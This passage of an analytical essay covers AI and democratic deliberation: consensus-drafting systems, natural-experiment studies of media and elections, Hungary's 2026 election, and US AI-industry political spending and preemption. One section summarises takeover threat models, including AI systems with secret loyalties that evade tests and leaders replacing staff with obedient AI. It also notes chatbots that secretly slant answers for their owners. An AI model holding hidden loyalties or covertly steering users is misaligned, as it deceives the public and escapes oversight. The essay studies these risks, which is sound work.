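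The system did not check facts, so a group could converge on a false belief and receive a well-written statement of it. Members also never spoke to each other, so they did not have to justify their views to someone who disagreed and could answer back, a requirement deliberative theorists value.

Governments have tried looser versions. In March 2024 Taiwan invited people by random text message to discuss online fraud and deepfake advertisements, and about 450 of them met in small video groups, with AI assisting the moderators. Parliament passed a law against such fraud that summer. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, about a tenth of the population, proposed ideas for the area's future and voted on one another's. They used Pol.is, a website that groups people by how they vote and does not allow replies, while Google's AI tools sorted and summarised the results.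 More than 2,300 ideas won at least 80% approval. But the participants were self-selected, and many of the popular ideas, such as preserving historic buildings, already had few opponents. Neither exercise had a comparison group, so they show that the method is practical but do not measure what AI added.

AI may also discourage people from taking part. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found that they were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be of lower quality. If those who distrust AI stay away, the remaining participants will agree more easily and represent the public less well.

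### When a common statement manufactures agreement

The Habermas Machine searches for the text that a group is most likely to endorse. A good mediator does this too, but so does someone who only wants signatures. The easiest way to win endorsement is to use vague wording. Five people might all endorse the sentence "Any identity scheme must be secure and respect privacy", although two of them would vote against every card the government could design. If the minister then announces that citizens support a secure identity scheme, he is claiming an agreement that the five never reached. A group that has agreed on something should give similar answers when it sees the actual bill, including its cost and penalties.

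The operator can also bias the draft. Biased writing assistants shift their users' opinions, and most users don't notice. A drafting system has added authority because it seems to speak for the group. One test of how much this matters would be to give similar groups two versions of the system, one secretly instructed to favour the card and the other to oppose it. If 70% of people endorsed the first system's statements and 68% endorsed the second's, endorsement would be weak evidence of what they thought. It would be much stronger evidence if people rejected or corrected the biased drafts.

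Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority views. An approval rate of 80% can also hide who the other 20% are. With the identity card, they might be the migrants whose records the police would search most often. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Sara Fish and colleagues propose producing several statements instead of one, chosen so that every sufficiently large group has a statement that represents it. When the public is divided, this would give the minister a more accurate result, though a less convenient one.

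Enríquez and colleagues would keep AI away from formal decisions and use it to support discussion among citizens. Even in that role, a ministry that publishes an AI-drafted statement should publish the original opinions, the rejected drafts and the final votes with it. Members who refused to endorse the statement should be able to attach their reasons in their own words, because the same system could soften their dissent when summarizing it.

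## What earlier control of the media did to elections

Some governments and media owners have controlled most of a country's television or press before an election. Economists have measured how such control affected actual votes, which the chatbot experiments did not record.

### Natural experiments

Researchers cannot assign half a country to watch state television, but people sometimes gain or lose a channel for reasons unrelated to politics. Economists call this a natural experiment. Suppose a hill blocks a television signal from one valley but not from the next. If people in the two valleys voted alike before the channel existed and differently afterwards, the channel is the likely cause. The comparison fails if the owner chose the transmitter's site with votes in mind, or if voting in the two valleys was already diverging. Researchers therefore check how people in both valleys voted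 before the channel arrived.

A channel reaches a whole town at once, so the differences these studies measure between towns include the effects of what viewers told their neighbours, which the feed experiments missed. The studies still miss changes that affect every town, such as a party rewriting its speeches to suit television.

### One channel among few or among many

The largest effect comes from Russia. During the December 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three quarters of the population could receive it. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, compared areas with different access to its signal. NTV lowered the vote for Unity, the government's party, by 8.9 percentage points, a very large effect given that Unity won only about 23% nationally. It also raised the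 combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

In a 2009 version of the paper, Enikolopov and colleagues used data on individuals to address the possibility that opposition supporters simply preferred NTV. People who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition, even after the researchers accounted for how they had planned to vote a month earlier. But NTV's owner backed one of the opposition blocs, so the result measures the effect of a rival channel rather than of balanced news. Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, took over NTV in 2001.

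Fox News, which Rupert Murdoch launched in the United States in October 1996, had a much smaller effect at first. Neighbouring towns got it in different years, depending on when their cable companies agreed to carry it. DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Fox News Effect* (2007) covers 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had Fox by 2000. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox than elsewhere. Those towns had not been moving towards the Republicans before Fox existed. The paper estimates the national effect at about 200,000 votes, probably enough to decide the extremely close election of 2000. Republicans also gained in Senate races that Fox had barely covered, which suggests that it changed viewers' general outlook as well as their opinion of one candidate.

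DellaVigna and Kaplan also estimated a persuasion rate, the share of viewers not already on the channel's side whom it won over. In simplified form,

persuasion rate = rise in vote share ÷ (rise in share of people watching × share of them not already convinced)

If a new channel attracts 10% of a town, half of those viewers already vote Republican, and the Republican share rises by 0.4 points, the rate is 0.4 ÷ (10 × 0.5), or 8% of the viewers who did not already vote Republican. For Fox, the rate was 3% to 8% when the researchers counted everyone who recalled watching in the past week, and 11% to 28% when they counted only those who had watched for at least half an hour without a break. The second range is higher because the same number of votes is divided by a smaller audience.

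By 2008 nearly every cable system carried Fox, so *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) compared places by Fox's channel number rather than by whether they had the channel. Channel numbers are a crude form of ranking, since people watch a channel more at number 25 than at number 65. Cable companies had often assigned them in the order in which channels joined. Lowering Fox's channel number by one standard deviation added about 2.5 minutes of viewing a week. This raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among people who watched more because of the channel's position. The cable number did not predict viewing by satellite subscribers in the same places, who had a different line-up.

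Martin and Yurukoglu also found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox on cable actually had it. With better data, DellaVigna and Kaplan's method gives an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points in 2000, close to the 0.46 points from Martin and Yurukoglu's own model. The model's estimates rise to 3.59 points in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008 because Fox's audience grew and its coverage became more conservative. These later figures are less certain because they extend the effect of a few extra minutes of viewing to the whole audience, and no second method supports them as one does for 2000.

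NTV may have moved more votes than Fox did in 2000 partly because Russian voters had weaker ties to their parties, some of which were only months old. Evidence from within each country suggests that access to other channels and sources of news also matters. Fox had less effect in towns with more cable channels. NTV had less effect on people who knew more about politics or had other sources of political news. It had more effect on pensioners, who watched far more television. Martin and Yurukoglu's model predicts much greater influence if one owner held all the cable news channels.

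Peru shows how much a government can pay to control the media, and how a single small outlet can undermine that control. In the 1990s, President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, politicians and television owners, and kept records. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido (2004) found that he paid a television owner about 100 times what he paid a judge or a politician. In September 2000, Canal N, a small cable channel he had not bought, broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman. Fujimori lost office that November.

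### Audiences that resist

The same medium can help or harm a government's opponents, depending on who runs it. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared areas with better and worse access to radio. While the democratic Weimar government broadcast political news in its own favour, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with better access. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and began pro-Nazi broadcasts. By the election of 5 March, about five weeks later, radio was helping the Nazis instead.

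Under the Nazi dictatorship, the effect of propaganda depended on what listeners already believed. Adena and colleagues found that it worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and reduced support for the Nazis' message where antisemitism had historically been weak. DellaVigna, Enikolopov and others found a similar backlash in Croatia, near the Serbian border. In villages where Croats could pick up Serbian public radio, which was not meant for them, extreme Croatian nationalists won more votes.

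### Habit and lack of curiosity

A channel can also change votes without broadcasting any politics. Silvio Berlusconi's network, Mediaset, reached different parts of Italy at different times in the early 1980s. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that people with early access were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party in 1994, when he first stood for office, and that the effect lasted for five elections. Mediaset showed only light entertainment until 1985, according to the 2015 version of the paper.

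The effect came mainly from the heaviest viewers, the very young and the elderly. Those who had watched as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, which Durante and colleagues think made them more vulnerable to populist rhetoric. This can't explain the effect on people who were already old in the 1980s. They may have kept watching Berlusconi's channels when the channels began to carry news. In either case, an audit of Mediaset's political content in 1984 would have missed the risk.

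Censorship can also survive because people don't look for what is missing. China blocks many foreign news sites, and *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports a randomised experiment on what happened when students in Beijing could reach them. The sample was 1,400, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information.

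For four months, the researchers also offered some students quizzes that paid $2.50 each and required visiting the Chinese edition of The New York Times. According to Lantern, which makes software for avoiding censorship, these students kept reading more foreign news after the payments stopped. By the end, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month to keep their access. The newly exposed students had become more pessimistic about the economy and more sceptical of the government. Across all outcomes, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 56th.

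The students passed little of this on to others. Chen and Yang conclude that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens had uncensored access. Yang told the American Economic Association that someone needs "to tell people where to look". The students' behavior complicates the test for manufactured consent, which is whether people could find the main opposing facts with ordinary effort. These students could have found them with their free access, but most did not try until somebody paid them.

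### Rulers who keep elections

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that many modern autocrats stay in power less through terror than by managing information to convince the public that they are competent. Ordinary citizens can't observe competence directly, so they judge it by their living standards and by what they hear. A smaller elite knows more, and the ruler can buy its silence, censor it, drown it out with propaganda or fall back on repression. He keeps elections because winning them makes him look popular. This kind of rule is harder to sustain when the informed group is large, or when living standards fall too far for propaganda to explain away.

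Social Europe's *Orbán’s Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story* (2026) applies the idea to Hungary under Viktor Orbán, who governed for 16 years. According to HotNews' *Căderea lui Viktor Orbán*, a foundation run by people close to his party, Fidesz, brought together 28 companies with about 500 publications, and the government exempted it from competition law. An editor at Klubrádió, a station that criticised the government and lost its licence in 2021, estimated that the government owned or controlled 95% of the media. The estimate comes from an opponent, but nobody disputes that Fidesz had an enormous advantage. Fidesz won four elections in a row.

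Orbán lost the April 2026 election. Péter Magyar's party, TISZA, won 141 of the 199 seats with 55.3% of the vote to Fidesz's 36.7%, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), an advocacy group's account. Fidesz had told voters that Magyar would drag the country into war, but the share of Hungarians who perceived a threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, and 62% rejected the claim that Ukraine and the West were trying to pull Hungary in (Social Europe). Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, campaigned on prices, public services and corruption. Voters could judge the first two from their own lives, but they knew of the war mostly at second hand, like the foreign affairs that worried Lippmann. Magyar also warned supporters to expect smears. According to Social Europe, Fidesz's leaders trusted their own media and failed to see how popular he had become.

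Fidesz's defeat shows that voters can remove a government that dominates the media. It doesn't show how many votes that dominance still won, because there is no similar election under a free press to compare it with. Fidesz had also kept winning through earlier years of corruption and poor services. Its control of the media was incomplete, too. Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages and posted many livestreams on social media platforms that Orbán's allies did not own. *Breaking the Spell* calls Orbán's AI-made propaganda a flop, but losing the election doesn't prove that it failed, just as Republican losses in the American midterms didn't prove that AI advertisements failed.

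### Comparing feeds and chatbots with older media

Whether these results apply to recommendation algorithms and chatbots depends on how the new systems differ from the old ones. If a difference gives whoever controls a feed or chatbot more influence than a broadcaster had, the older effects are a minimum estimate for the new systems, and if it gives that person less influence, they are a maximum.

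| Difference | Feeds and chatbots compared with older media | Older effects are |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of ownership | A few large companies, but many other sources of news | A ceiling while those sources remain |
| Individual tailoring | Each person can receive a different message | A floor |
| Visibility to outsiders | Rivals and researchers can't see most of what users see | Neither |
| Ease of exit | Switching is easy for anyone who wants to | A ceiling compared with Russia, neither compared with Fox |

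No feed or chatbot now dominates political news as government television did in Russia in 1999. Only about 10% of people use chatbots for news in a given week, and most also have access to broadcasters, newspapers and rival platforms. So an owner who slanted one feed would probably shift the vote by less than the 8.9 points in Russia. The effect could exceed that if one company's model answered most people's searches and summarised most of their news, even under several brand names.

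Tailoring matters mainly because it can avoid a backlash. Suppose a broadcast raises support for the identity card by three points among the 60% of voters who are open to it, and lowers it by two points among the hostile 40%. Overall support rises by one point (0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2). A feed that showed the same message only to receptive voters would raise it by 1.8 points. The extra 0.8 points come from choosing the audience and don't depend on personalised wording, which added little in the chatbot experiments. This advantage would shrink if hostile voters heard about the campaign from friends or reporters.

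Opponents can't answer private chatbot conversations as they could answer Fox, whose slant Martin and Yurukoglu could measure from transcripts. But an owner who wants to keep a chatbot's slant secret has to keep it small, because people notice obvious changes, as they did with Grok. Fox didn't have to hide its slant, and Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that its coverage was much more conservative than would have attracted the most viewers. Nobody has measured whether a small hidden slant changes more votes than a large open one.

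Chatbot users can switch sources more easily than Russians outside NTV's range, who had no other independent national channel, because anyone can open a second chatbot in seconds. However, Fox's viewers could change channel just as quickly, and DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the channel's effect had not declined by 2004. Like the students in Beijing, people benefit from an alternative only if they have some reason to try it, and a biased answer about the identity card may look like any other answer.

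Regulators have sometimes required media companies to put alternative news sources where people will come across them. When the cable company Comcast merged with NBC Universal, which owned MSNBC, the Federal Communications Commission required it to place independent news channels such as Bloomberg near MSNBC and CNN in its line-up. Viewers who would never have searched for Bloomberg could then find it a few channels away.

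## Could damaged deliberation stop democracies from correcting AI-enabled power?

Hungarian voters removed a government that had dominated the media for years. Some researchers fear that AI will make such corrections less likely, because it could give a few people more power while weakening the public reasoning that might check them. AI-enabled power is the power that a company, government or group holds because it owns, controls or has privileged access to AI systems. The argument has six premises:

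1. AI gives some people power that others need to check.
2. The check requires citizens to notice a misuse, judge it, agree on a response and act.
3. Feeds and generated content weaken at least one of these steps enough to matter.
4. The damage favours the people who hold AI-enabled power, and their rivals don't cancel it out.
5. Courts, legislatures, the press, employees and competitors do not make up for the loss.
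6. Repair comes too late.

If all six are true, democratic correction becomes unreliable.

### What "unreliable" means

Correction can be unreliable without being impossible. Suppose a minister uses AI to search identity-card records for people who have criticised him. The chance that enough citizens notice is 0.9, and the chance that they judge the search correctly is also 0.9. The chances that they agree on a response and that they act on it effectively are 0.8 each. If the four steps are independent, the chance of a correction is

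0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.52

If each chance falls by 0.1, it becomes

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.31

Every step still succeeds at least 70% of the time, but the chance that the minister is corrected for the search falls from 52% to 31%. If he would gain as much by escaping a correction as he would lose by suffering one, he would now gain from the search on average, where before he would have lost.

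The steps are unlikely to be independent. A shocking case is easier both to notice and to agree about, so successes tend to come together. Failures do too, since a feed that hides the story makes every step harder. Before the damage, the four steps fail in 10%, 10%, 20% and 20% of cases. If those failures never coincide, 40% of misuses are corrected. If they coincide as much as possible, 80% are. After the damage, the share corrected could be anywhere from 0% to 70%, depending on how much the failures coincide. The steps also have no fixed order, since a court ruling may be what first makes the public notice. The example shows how small losses can multiply, but nobody has measured the real chances.

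### Power that depends on fewer people

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse his orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that he would need far fewer of them if AI systems that always obeyed him could do their work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group might seize power this way even in an established democracy. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that ordinary tests miss. A few people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

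These dangers are still projections. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who share the concern, say autonomous military systems are still largely in development. They also note that open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run, now come close to the best commercial ones. That spreads AI-enabled power more widely, although a few companies still control the supply of advanced chips. The AI-enabled power that exists today takes more familiar forms, including control over what popular feeds and assistants show, and the wealth and political access that come with running a leading AI company.

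Public deliberation protects against a coup mainly before it happens. Once a group controls an automated army, it hardly matters whether citizens understand what has happened. Voters would have to demand safeguards, such as independent tests of AI systems for secret loyalties, against a kind of coup that has never occurred. This is difficult because a future danger is harder to notice than a present abuse.

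### Whether correction depends on citizens

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that governments answer to citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes, work and military service. States that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable, and AI could have a similar effect if it replaced workers, soldiers and officials. Their argument builds on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any coup. Each decision to hand a task to AI might be sensible, but together they would leave institutions with less reason to serve people.

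In that case, citizens might notice the problem, judge it correctly and agree on a response, but still fail to correct it because a strike would no longer do the government much harm. Better recommendation algorithms would not restore citizens' leverage, though better deliberation might have led them to protect it earlier. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a reason to doubt that good public reasoning is enough to correct AI-enabled power.

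Other scholars doubt that citizens' beliefs matter much. Nancy Bermeo's *Ordinary People in Extraordinary Times* (2003) examined democracies that collapsed in interwar Europe and South America, and mostly blamed political elites rather than ordinary people. Larry Bartels's *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023) makes a similar case about present-day Europe. On his account, leaders in Hungary and Poland won office on ordinary grounds and then weakened democratic checks without popular demand for it. If Bermeo and Bartels are right, it matters more whether party leaders and judges resist an abuse than whether voters have an accurate picture of it.

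But leaders also consider what voters will tolerate. In survey experiments published in 2020, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik found that only a small fraction of Americans would abandon their own party's candidate for behaving undemocratically. Elites may start the erosion, but they take a smaller risk if their supporters never hear of the abuse or believe it was justified. Citizens' judgment therefore matters most where elites are divided and the next election could remove the people responsible.

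### How AI could weaken each step

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues name seven failure modes. Each affects at least one of the four steps of a correction, although they did not sort the modes by step.

| Failure mode | What happens | Steps most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Many people rely on similar models, so fewer ways of describing a problem reach the public | Notice, judge |
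| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that remember and please their users harden the views those users already hold | Judge, agree |
| Congested bureaucracy | Cheap letters, appeals and requests overwhelm officials | Act |
| Epistemic flood | Producing a plausible claim costs much less than checking it | Notice, judge |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how an AI system reached a decision | Notice, judge |
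| Normative centralization | Governments that buy a model also import its developer's values | Judge, act |
| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens less | Act |

Several of these problems could happen even if AI models never produced false or misleading content. Enough accurate, polite letters can overwhelm officials. After the 2020 election, activists without advanced AI sent Maricopa County, Arizona, so many public records requests that it had to divert staff from election work.

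Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider all seven already visible to some degree, but they may be too small to stop a correction. The feed experiments found small effects on attitudes, and the effects of persuasive chatbots mostly faded. None of these studies tested whether people failed to notice or punish an abuse of power. The best defence of the premise is that small average effects could still matter in a close vote, or if many people took the same mistake from one source. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose simulations to find out, for example, how many AI-generated comments would prevent an agency from picking out the useful ones.

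MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's effect on reasoning to be positive overall. They describe systems that could quickly add context to misleading claims, forecasters whose records anyone could check, and advisers that could help governments anticipate a policy's effects. They also assume that people in a competitive market will prefer honest and reliable models. The experiments on flattering chatbots and personalised feeds give some reason to doubt that assumption, because participants often preferred the version that was worse for their judgment.

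Their forecast concerns much more capable AI than people use today, so it could be right even if current feeds do harm. They also raise a problem that persuasion experiments rarely test. If people know that AI can argue well for anything, they may stubbornly ignore its good arguments too. For example, a journalist's AI tool might correctly work out that the minister had searched for his critics, and the public might dismiss the finding as another clever argument.

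### Who gains from a confused public

The owner of a feed or assistant can slant what users see, and critics can't easily answer a message they never saw. Even when nothing is slanted, confusion can help powerful companies. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* notes that it is much easier to stop or dilute a US federal bill than to pass one, since a bill has to get through both chambers and avoid a veto. If voters are too divided to press for a rule, a company that opposes the rule gets its way by default.

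The same obstacles work against the company when it needs Congress to act. AI developers that dislike state laws want a federal law to override those laws, but a confused or divided Congress leaves them in place. A public that has become generally distrustful may also distrust AI companies. So damage to public reasoning doesn't consistently favour these companies, and its political effect depends on who benefits when nothing changes.

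Rivalry offers some protection, but only on questions the rivals disagree about. Two AI companies may pay for opposing campaigns about safety tests while both wanting more data centres. A voter who heard from both would learn a lot about safety tests but might never hear the case against building more data centres.

### Checks that do not wait for voters

A judge can stop the minister's search without any public debate. An official can leak it, or a newspaper can expose it. Unlike an election, these checks may need only a few well-informed people, and they can alert everyone else to an abuse.

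Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give three reasons why AI could weaken legal oversight. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and lawyers have no reliable way to cross-examine the model. A system can also make millions of decisions, far more than courts can review one at a time. Finally, trade secrets and contracts can prevent investigators from accessing the model. Human officials hide their reasons too, but a court can question them under oath and punish them for lying.

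A legislature could reduce the problem by barring agencies from using AI systems that don't keep adequate records. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend logging the information, instructions and model version behind each decision. They also recommend that governments buy from several providers, so that one company's model does not shape every agency's judgment. However, officials who benefit from secrecy have little reason to impose these measures.

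Employees have already shown some power. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a planned $25 million donation to an industry campaign group in 2026 after massive pushback from staff, according to NDTV Profit. He had already given the same amount that year, so the protest limited his spending without reversing it. Employees have this influence because the company needs them, so it would weaken in the situation Davidson and colleagues fear, where AI does most of the work.

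### Whether repair comes in time

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, while elections and public hearings kept roughly their present pace. To illustrate the difficulty, they imagine the events of the past century happening at ten times their actual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that deciding within 24 hours would have been far riskier.

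Some misuses might also be impossible to undo. Voters can repeal a bad identity-card law, but a ruler with an automated army could ignore their vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that he could keep his AI systems loyal over the years by repeatedly replacing them with fresh copies of one loyal model.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that institutions may now have years instead of decades to adapt to new technology, and that the concentration of wealth could weaken them while they try. They are responding to the common view that societies will adapt as they did to the printing press and the internet. Yet their paper also describes a fairly quick repair in Taiwan. After a citizens' assembly on deepfake advertisements, parliament passed a law on the problem, and advertisements that impersonated public figures fell by 94% within a year. The figure doesn't isolate the law's effect, but the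 case shows that a government can respond quickly to a visible problem that people agree about.

Time also matters because a correction that fails once can succeed later. In the minister example, two independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success from 52% to 77%, or from 31% to 53% after the damage. Repeated elections can make up for a lot of poor judgment if the misuse is reversible. They help much less if whatever defeated the first attempt, such as a slanted feed, is still there for the second. In Hungary, Orbán's opponents failed to remove his government at three elections before they succeeded in 2026.

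### The AI industry in the 2026 elections

The dispute over AI regulation in the United States is an early test of the strength of democratic checks on a rich industry with growing AI-enabled power. Both the industry and a worried public put pressure on elected officials. The dispute is a weaker test of the effect of feeds and chatbots, because the industry's main known methods were donations, advertising and lobbying, which oil and tobacco companies used long before AI.

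In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In NBC's exit poll at the November 2026 midterms, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Neither result shows that people would choose a candidate based on this issue. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that voters did not yet rank AI among their main concerns.

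Two networks of political committees, Leading the Future and Public First, spent heavily on the 2026 election. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation to replace varied state laws, while Public First wants stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* describes their funding, and NDTV Profit reports the results.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
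|---|---|---|
| Main sources of money | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The success rates are weak evidence of influence. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. It was also unclear whether all of them would support its policies. The group spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the successful candidate for governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

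Both networks concentrated on primaries. An analysis by The Intercept, cited by HR NEWS, put their combined primary spending at $50.7 million and found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. A primary in a safe district can effectively decide who goes to Congress, usually with far fewer voters than a general election. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that by April, Leading the Future was claiming victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois.

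The spending was less successful in November. Laurie Buckhout, one of the North Carolina winners, lost the general election, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. So did Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican backed with $4.8 million from two committees linked to the industry. Trump had won her state by 18 points in 2024. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, present the midterms as a rejection of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. They also describe national conditions that strongly disadvantaged Republicans, so many of these candidates might have lost even if AI had not been an issue.

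### The campaign against Alex Bores

New York state assembly member Alex Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a state law that requires transparency from developers of the most capable AI models. In 2026 he ran for Congress in a safely Democratic district in Manhattan, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35%, with most of the votes counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

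Bores had regulated the industry that opposed him, but its spending may not explain his defeat. Committees that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him, over twice as much as Leading the Future spent against him. Lasher had been the favourite from the start, and had the backing of the retiring congressman and the governor, as well as at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

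The campaign against Bores may have helped him. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31% the day before the vote. The attack brought him national coverage and mobilised donors. Nobody can separate these effects from those of the advertisements, because there was no similar race without the advertisements. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either side's AI money.

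Transformer reports that the advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company, and for taking donations from its employees and support from rival committees. A voter could learn all this without learning why AI investors wanted him to lose. The advertisements were a poor contribution to deliberation, but they fell short of manufactured consent because the national press covered the sponsors' motives and Bores had enough money to explain them.

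Other candidates may still draw a lesson from his defeat. Transformer compares the campaign to the crypto industry's 2024 spending against Senator Sherrod Brown, which served as a warning to politicians not to cross the industry. If legislators now avoid proposing AI rules because they fear an expensive primary, the effect will not appear in any vote count. But Brown won back a Senate seat in 2026, and Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado, won House seats with help from Public First.

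### State laws and the attempts to override them

States have passed most of the AI legislation. In September 2025 California passed Wiener's law, which requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, so Bores's defeat came too late to prevent it. On 1 May 2026 Connecticut passed a bipartisan bill on AI in employment, consumer systems and services for young people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

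AI companies object to having to follow many different laws, and a single national standard could be simpler without being weaker. The dispute is over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Its supporters have tried several routes:

| Date | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A freeze on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it |
| November 2025 | A search for another bill that could carry similar language | Failed |
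| December 2025 | An executive order that set up a task force to sue states and cut some broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws | Several required steps had stalled by May 2026 |
| March 2026 | A White House framework that asked Congress for one national standard | No legal force |
| June 2026 | A draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years | Its sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
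| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that conflicting state laws are invalid | Not a statute, and critics dispute the agency's authority |

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported the November attempt. By the following March, Republican leaders were considering attaching preemption to a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found that states kept legislating while federal agencies missed steps the executive order required. By 29 November 2026, none of the main attempts had become a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

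Colorado is a clearer success for opponents of regulation. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it.

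Preemption could also bring stronger federal rules. The June draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from regulating how companies build AI for three years, but it would also require the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

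The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the midterms, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. This would let a state respond to a new danger while Congress was still debating it.

### Evidence for and against working correction

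The public noticed that AI might need checking, and most people judged that it did. This is evidence against the idea that AI companies already control public opinion about themselves. Voters in 43 cities also approved limits on data centres. But the worried majority may not be well informed. The exit poll did not test whether people knew what the state laws required or which risks those laws addressed.

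Researchers could look more directly for damage to public judgment on this subject by asking the assistants of companies on both sides of the dispute the same questions about the RAISE Act and comparing the answers with the companies' lobbying positions. If each assistant consistently favored its owner's position, that would show that the products were distorting the debate about their own regulation. If the answers covered the main arguments fairly, AI might instead be helping voters to restrain the industry.

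Independent institutions also provided some check. Senators from both parties rejected the first freeze, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the executive order's approach. AI companies and their leaders funded opposing campaigns, but Public First depended on Anthropic, so one AI company paid for much of the opposition to other AI companies. If Anthropic's interests changed, the campaign for stricter rules could lose much of its funding, however many voters supported it.

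National action has been the weakest step. Congress had not passed a law on the safety of the most capable models by the end of November 2026, despite broad support for rules. This fits the argument that citizens can agree and still fail to check AI-enabled power, but it doesn't show that feeds or generated content were responsible. For many years, large majorities of Americans have supported background checks on all gun sales without getting that law either. Low priority among voters, organised opposition and the Senate's usual need for 60 votes can explain a delay even if public reasoning is undamaged.

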